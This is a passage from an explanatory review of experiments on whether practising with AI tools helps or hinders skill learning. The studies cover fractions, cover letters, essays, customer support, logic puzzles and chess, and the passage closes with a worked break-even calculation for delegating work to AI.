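
Students with the guided tutor scored more than twice as well in practice as students with books, but did not do detectably better on the exam. They still believed the tutor had improved their exam results. Students with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less. A school that relied on practice scores or students' opinions would have judged both chatbots a success.

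### Cover letters

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for writing. In their first experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a poor cover letter, then read a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. A randomly chosen third practised on a new letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles. Another third practised alone, and the rest did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve another letter without AI, with a reward for doing well.

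People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. When most participants returned for another test the next day, the difference was 0.41. The AI group had put less effort into practising, with about a quarter as many keystrokes and slightly less time spent. In a separate group of 150 people asked to predict the result, 65% expected practising alone to work better.

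The advantage may matter less to an employer than these scores suggest. GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so people could score well by imitating the tool's style. Another AI model and two human graders gave similar scores, but they used the same principles. When other people compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, writers who had practised with AI won 54% of their comparisons and writers who had practised alone won 50%.

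The researchers also compared the tool with expert help in an experiment with 2,997 people. Forty-nine professional editors, with an average of 25 years' experience, revised some participants' letters and gave them advice. People who practised with AI later scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than people who had an editor's help. Human judges were equally likely to interview people from either group, so the AI group's lead may come mostly from following the five principles more closely. Both groups scored higher than people who searched Google for tips and examples.

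A final experiment, with 2,003 people, helps explain the benefit. Some participants only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten, without practising. They later wrote as well as people who had practised with the tool and better than people who had practised alone, despite spending the least time. The benefit apparently came from seeing a good example. A textbook example might therefore work just as well, but the researchers did not test one.

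### Studying a new topic and writing about it a week later

Lira and colleagues tested people after at most one day. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) waited about a week before testing. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the US, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Everyone received a short introductory text. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about two-thirds of them did. The other half had the text and the web.

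| | Without AI | Allowed to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 63.0% |
| Knowledge test a week later | 49.5% | 54.6% |

Everyone took both tests without AI, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating, because proctors caught or students admitted more rule-breaking on that test among those who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of that gain. It should matter less for the later test, which had different questions.

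Students who used AI did not write clearly better essays than those who didn't. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI, and the students who had used it for the first one scored about 0.4 points higher out of 10 for style and for relevance to the question. Their lead in overall quality was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Their total time hardly changed, at about 33 of the 35 minutes, partly because they had little else to do in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes warn that students working at home might use AI to finish early. People who judge AI by the time it saves would count that as a benefit, but students in this trial may have learned more because they spent the saved time studying.

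About half of the AI users asked mainly for explanations or other help with their own work, and a third had the AI do the work. Students who had it write for them produced much better essays at first, but that lead disappeared a week later. Students who used it for help kept more of their gain on the knowledge test. As in the fractions experiment, the students chose these uses themselves. The groups were also small, and their knowledge gains a week later were close (0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations).

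### Customer-support agents during AI outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, in both speed and quality.

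When software outages interrupted the AI's suggestions, agents still worked more productively than they had before they used AI. They had apparently learned something from the suggestions, such as how to diagnose a common problem or phrase a reply. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the research, notes that the gains were larger among agents who had used the assistant more and followed its advice more closely.

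The outages served as unannounced tests with real customers, so they were more realistic than a laboratory exam. But this part of the study is a natural experiment, and agents also improve through ordinary experience. The assistant was introduced gradually, so some agents were still working without it while others had it, which helps separate the effect of AI from that of experience. The link with following the assistant's advice is weaker evidence, because agents who follow it closely may also be keener to learn.

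The most skilled agents gained little speed from the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. With AI available, the agents with the highest previous customer ratings received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These agents also spent longer away from each chat when they used AI, perhaps because it disrupted a routine that already worked. These declines occurred while the agents had AI, so they are not evidence of lost skill.

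### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the AI gave people, what everyone else did meanwhile and when the test took place.

| Experiment | Help from AI | What people without AI did | Test without AI | Result after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, corrected fractions | Correct answers on request | Solved the problems and saw corrections | At once | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Answers, about half of them wrong | Practised with books and notes | Same session | Worse |
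| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Hints | Practised with books and notes | Same session | No clear change |
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | A rewritten letter | Rewrote the letter alone, or did not practise | At once and a day later | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations, summaries and drafts | Read and searched the web | At once and a week later | Better |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Answered customers without suggestions | During outages | Better |

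People can learn from an answer only if it shows them how to produce the next one. The answer to one of the fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, is 11/20, which does not show that the first step is to find a common denominator. A rewritten cover letter, by contrast, shows most of what the writer has to do. Lira and colleagues give this difference as a reason their result may not apply to mathematics or programming. In the coding-library trial, too, people could hand in finished code without learning how the library worked.

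AI help can improve learning in mathematics, though. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people that used worked solutions from ChatGPT as hints. Learners who received these hints improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for people who had no help. Students can learn from a worked solution if they read it, and a chatbot will usually supply one when asked.

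How much the comparison groups learned from practising may matter just as much. People improve at fractions by doing them, especially when they see the right answer after a mistake, so a person who copies answers misses useful practice. Rewriting a cover letter without AI seems to teach very little, since a day later people who had done so wrote no better than people who had not practised. Those who let the AI do the rewriting therefore missed almost nothing. Before delegating a task to AI, an employer could check whether people get better at it by doing it themselves.

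The timing of the test explains less. Lira and colleagues and Contractor and Reyes found gains both immediately and later, so an early test does not always make AI look harmful. But testing later could still change the negative results. If people solved fewer fraction problems because they missed having the chatbot, the gap might close overnight, but it would probably remain if they had learned less. Nobody has repeated the fractions experiment with a test a week later.

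Beginners do not always learn more than others from AI. The least skilled support agents gained most while they had AI. But at Middlebury, students with the lowest grades or admissions scores gained almost nothing on the first knowledge test, while most stronger students gained more, though these subgroups were small. One possible reason for the difference is that a support agent can pick up a good phrase by using it repeatedly, whereas a student has to know what to ask.

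Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments, in subjects from dentistry to programming. On average, people who had learned with AI scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it. That average combines guided tutors with open chatbots, so it does not predict the effect of any particular tool. The 13 experiments do not include the fractions and reading experiments, the coding-library trial or the cover letters, although Contractor and Reyes discuss all of these elsewhere.

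### Slower learning and lost skill

People who practise with AI can score lower than people who practise alone without having lost any skill. Suppose two groups can each solve half of a set of problems. After an hour of practice, the group that worked alone solves 65% and the group that used a chatbot solves 58%. The chatbot group is seven points behind the other group but eight points above where it started.

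Liu and colleagues come closest to showing a loss of skill, because they compared people with their own earlier scores. People who mainly asked the chatbot for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the easy problems at the start, while people without AI stayed about level. But the final test was harder, since two of its three problems took several steps and the early ones took only one. People without AI may have stayed level because practice made up for the difficulty, and those who copied may have scored lower because they had not practised, without any decline in their ability.

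Bastani and colleagues did not test students on each topic before they practised, so their trial cannot show a loss either. Its result is consistent with slower learning, or with never-skilling if the students never catch up. That is a serious problem for a student who will need the mathematics next year, but it differs from losing a skill, as may have happened to the Finnish accountants who could once do their work by hand. A 15-minute experiment also provides little evidence about how fast skills fade after decades of practice.

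## Quick help: experiments that change the time and effort of asking AI

In several experiments on practising with AI, people chose whether to ask for answers or hints. Researchers can influence that choice by changing how much time and effort a request takes, how much the AI reveals in response, or what people hear about the tool beforehand.

### Does the description of a tool matter?

A model by Contractor and Reyes gives a theoretical reason to think that the time-saving frame, which counts only the minutes saved now, could change what people do. In the model, a student hands an essay to AI if the AI's version is good enough compared with the student's own. The more the student values the knowledge that comes from writing, the better the AI's version has to be. An employer who praises a chatbot only for its speed might therefore lead people to delegate tasks they would otherwise learn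 from.

No known experiment tests this directly. A direct test would give everyone the same tool, tell some people that it saves time and others that it helps them learn, record how much they delegate, and later test them without it. The available evidence is indirect because researchers changed something else.

The closest evidence comes from two trials at a Chilean university, reported in *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026). Gallegos built a chatbot for an econometrics course, and before the midterm the course team emailed randomly chosen students, urging them to try it. Before the final exam, the team emailed a new random selection of students, recommending the chatbot as a tutor and including prompts to copy. One prompt told the chatbot not to give the final answer.

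| Emails | Students in the trial | Rise in the share using the chatbot | Effect on exam grade, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Try it", before the midterm | 303 | 11 percentage points | +0.05 (−0.17 to 0.28) |
| "Use it as a tutor", before the final | 289 | 11 percentage points | +0.22 (0.02 to 0.41) |

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than getting people to use the tool. But the two margins of error overlap widely and the exams were different, so the trials don't establish that the tutor emails worked better. They also don't isolate the effect of the emails' wording, because any student who pasted in the prompts also changed what the chatbot did. None of the emails promised to save time.

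Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Franco and colleagues in which written guidance made students paste fewer questions into a chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

*Competitive students use ChatGPT to memorize trivia instead of actually learning* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Schmidt, Obergassel and Roelle that changed students' goals instead. The researchers gave 104 students a fixed 20 minutes to study four ideas from social psychology with ChatGPT, so nobody could save time. Students told to outperform the others asked for more names and dates, and later explained the ideas less well than students told to aim for a deep understanding. The groups did about equally well at applying the ideas to new situations.

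What people are told about an AI can change how they use it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI's writing suggestions after seeing a description of its supposed values. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), brief instruction led programming students to write prompts better suited to learning. The researchers think many students had assumed that a chatbot was for getting answers. These results make it plausible that a promise to save time would also have an effect, though neither study tested one.

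### A small charge for each request

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how easy it was to get help. They had 124 American graduates solve puzzles in which five logical statements determine the correct order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes, then worked alone again. During practice, two of the three groups could click a button to learn the position of one object. The researchers called this AI, but it was a simple program that always gave a correct position.

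Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents during practice, and each request for help deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, or about 1.5 or 2.7 cents. Neither group had to wait longer or type more to get help.

| | No AI | Requests cost 0.18 points | Requests cost 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average requests during practice | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement between the tests, in correct positions per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
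| Seconds per puzzle in the final test | 92 | 87 | 112 |

People asked for help about twice as often when asking took less time and effort. Wu and colleagues report p < 0.10 for this difference, using a one-sided test for an increase. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.14, so the evidence is weak even for this expected effect.

All three groups got better at the puzzles, so skills don't seem to have declined overall. In the final test, people who had practised with quick help were as accurate as people without AI but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle (p = 0.01). They also improved less in correct positions per minute, which combines speed and accuracy, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives some evidence that quick help slows learning, but the result depends on the measure used.

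The results so far compare randomly assigned groups. The researchers also compared people who had asked for help with people who had not, but this shows only a correlation. Of the 82 people who could ask, 33 never did. In the final test, people who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and everyone else placed 3.86. Asking may have reduced their learning, or people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more.

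Wu and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting for how well people did in the first test. After this, the number of requests was not linked to improvement. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked improved more, but the margin of error around that effect extends almost to zero. They may also have been more interested in the puzzles, which would help them learn with or without AI.

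### Revealing one position or three

A companion experiment varied how much each request revealed. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 people similar puzzles. Some had no AI, some could learn the position of one object from it, and some could learn the positions of three. Those with AI could ask once per puzzle, and if they asked and then solved the puzzle, they lost 0.2 points.

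Compared with the group without AI, people who could see three positions did better during practice (p < 0.10) and about as well afterwards. People who could see only one position did no better during practice and somewhat worse afterwards (p = 0.08). This is contrary to the expectation that people learn less from a tool that does more of the work. A single position may interrupt people's reasoning without showing them much about how the solution fits together.

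That explanation is a guess, and the result may not hold up. In the experiment on prices, people who paid 0.18 points for one position had nearly the same arrangement but did not do clearly worse than people without AI.

Wu and colleagues also matched people who used AI with people who had scored about the same on the first test but never used it. Those who had asked for help on more than 40% of the practice puzzles later took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, compared with 78 seconds and 5.0 objects for their matches. Lighter users did about as well as their matches. This is again a correlation, since people with the same starting score can differ in patience or interest.

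An average can also hide opposite effects on stronger and weaker solvers. Among people who had started above the median, those who could see three positions later placed 5.2 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.8 for those without AI. Among people who had started below it, the figures were 2.6 and 3.4. The weaker solvers had asked the AI earlier and more often, so generous help may have widened the gap, but each subgroup had only about 20 people.

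### Chess players with a button for the best move

The puzzle experiments took about an hour, but *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) followed chess players for 12 weeks. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), describes the participants as 216 members of chess clubs with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. They received $10 and could earn up to $150 in bonuses, so they had some reason to take the training seriously.

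Everyone practised against a chess program set to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, explains that all players received an alert when a position contained an especially good move, but the alert did not say what the move was. If a player missed the move, the platform showed and explained it. Some players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

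Players who had only alerts improved by 64%, compared with 30% for players who also had the button. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, one of the researchers adds that players with the button did better during training games but worse in later tests without AI. They asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 in the last.

They also played 24% fewer training games, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%, still well above 30%. Most of the harm seems to have come from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

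The players knew they were relying on the button too much. Many said in surveys that it reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. When asked what help they would want in future training, 40% of players with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but strong players did not lose less than beginners.

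The researchers present the experiment as a comparison between help that players control and help that the system controls. But the button also gave a different kind of help, because it revealed the move before the player had tried to find it. Players might have learned just as little if the system had controlled when moves were revealed. To separate the two explanations, some players would need a button that gave only alerts.

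The result also doesn't show that training with the button was worse than no training. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than players who had not used the platform, though those players were not randomly assigned.

### Making people think first

Giving help only on request can also reduce reliance on AI, compared with showing everyone the answer. In a 2021 experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had some people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, made others wait for it, and showed it to others only if they asked. All three arrangements made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing it at once with an explanation. Asking was an extra step for these people, unlike for the chess players, whose button saved them effort.

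People gave the lowest ratings to the arrangements that reduced over-reliance most, just as groups disliked the most effective devil's advocate in the experiment on reoffending. These arrangements also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped other people. A 30-second delay on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to a working day, though people can use some of that time to think.

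Requiring people to answer first makes them practise, but it did not stop the radiologists in Milan from giving up many correct ratings. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues that added a different kind of effort. Learners who had to take notes while using a chatbot scored 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher on a later test.

Another option is to let people ask for answers but show them how they are using the tool. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without AI. The chatbot offered guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. In two groups, a short message after each problem described how the person had used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice and what to notice next.

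The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers with points. People got ten points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Practised with | Full answers requested | Solved on the test | Mental effort in practice, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 7.6 |
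| AI | 18% of problems | 62% | 7.6 |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% | 7.2 |
| AI and reward | 15% | 58% | 7.8 |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% | 7.5 |

People who received feedback had about half the odds of requesting an answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). Their odds of solving a test problem were about 50% higher (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both results are significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, which look only for improvement, but fall just short of significance in the more common two-sided tests. Another experiment should replicate them before anyone relies on the effect.

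Feedback did not make people noticeably better than those who had practised without AI. About 38% of people requested at least one full answer with feedback, and 39% did with AI alone. Feedback mainly seems to have made people less likely to keep requesting answers. After requesting one, they requested the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

Awareness had not protected the chess players, but this feedback came after every problem, just before people decided how to tackle the next one, and that timing may be why it helped. People who received it did not predict their own test scores more accurately, which also suggests that it worked more as a reminder of what they already knew than as new information.

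The reward reduced overall use of the chatbot but did not clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve test results. People offered the reward reported more mental effort than people given feedback. Such a reward may therefore discourage people from asking for useful hints as well as answers.

Maier and colleagues found no clear loss from AI alone, unlike Liu and colleagues in their fractions experiments. Maier and colleagues think having to ask explicitly for an answer may have been enough to discourage copying. The people in their experiment also knew that a test without AI was coming, while those in the fractions experiments did not.

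Withholding answers completely has other drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite research in which this discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. People can also often open another chatbot without such limits. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that instead helps people make more specific requests. By a later session, its users had retained what they learned, while users of an ordinary assistant had lost some of it. The reported difference of 1.1 standard deviations is large enough to need confirmation.

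### When the minutes saved are worth it

An invented example shows how to compare time saved now with time lost later. The purchasing employee uses a chatbot for 100 letters in a year and saves 15 minutes on each, or 25 hours in total. Because she has had less practice, a letter without the chatbot then takes her 50 minutes instead of 40. That is 25% longer, slightly more than the 21% gap between puzzle solvers with quick help and those without AI. The calculation is the same whether she has become slower or has failed to become faster.

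Let s be the minutes saved on each of n letters with the chatbot, and d the extra minutes on each of m later letters without it. She breaks even when

n × s = m × d

With these figures, 100 × 15 = m × 10, so m is 150. She would have to write 150 letters, a year and a half of work, without the chatbot before the time lost equaled the time saved.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a different turning point, after which a person who delegates performs worse than they would have without AI. In the example, the employee passes that point with her first slow letter, but she still has 25 saved hours to use up.

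She would probably also get faster again with practice. If the extra time shrinks by a tenth with each letter, the total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … minutes, which never exceeds 100. She would then have saved time overall even if she never regained access to the chatbot.

In many jobs people use AI for most cases and have to do the rest by hand. If q is the share of letters she writes without the chatbot, she breaks even when (1 − q) × s = q × d, or

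q = s ÷ (s + d)

| Minutes saved per letter with AI | Extra minutes per letter without it | Break-even share of letters without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 15 | 45 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 38 | 5% |

Delegation saves time as long as the actual share is below the break-even share in the last column. The saving has to be measured, because people can misjudge it as badly as the programmers in METR's first trial did. If she believes she saves 15 minutes but really saves five, the break-even share is 33% rather than 60%.

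Delegating to AI saves time overall in most of these cases, so an argument against it usually needs a reason other than total time. Someone who often works without AI stays in practice, so the extra time should be short. Someone who rarely works without it may face a long delay when they do, but too rarely to cancel out the time saved.

Suppose, for example, that a letter she writes without the chatbot is now five percentage points more likely to contain a mistake that takes ten hours to fix. This adds 30 minutes per letter on average, which raises d from 10 to 40 and lowers the break-even share from 60% to 27%. The timing can also matter, as it did for the Finnish accountants. A pilot's mistake may cause an accident, and minutes are the wrong unit for measuring that harm.

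The calculation also depends on somebody needing the finished work. Nobody needs the answers to a pupil's homework, so practice is almost the only benefit of doing it. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, they finished homework 30% faster and scored 18% higher on it, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months.

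FutureEd describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues that compares students' results on different types of mathematics problem. After ChatGPT's release, the share of word problems that students solved in supervised tests fell from about 80% to 60%. Their results on graphing problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot, did not fall. The study was not a randomized experiment, and students who turned to AI may also have been losing interest in school, but a general decline in mathematics would probably have affected both types of problem.

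Strömberg and colleagues report that the losses in the Chinese data were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally quickly and got high marks for it. AI users who spent about as long on homework as other students lost little.
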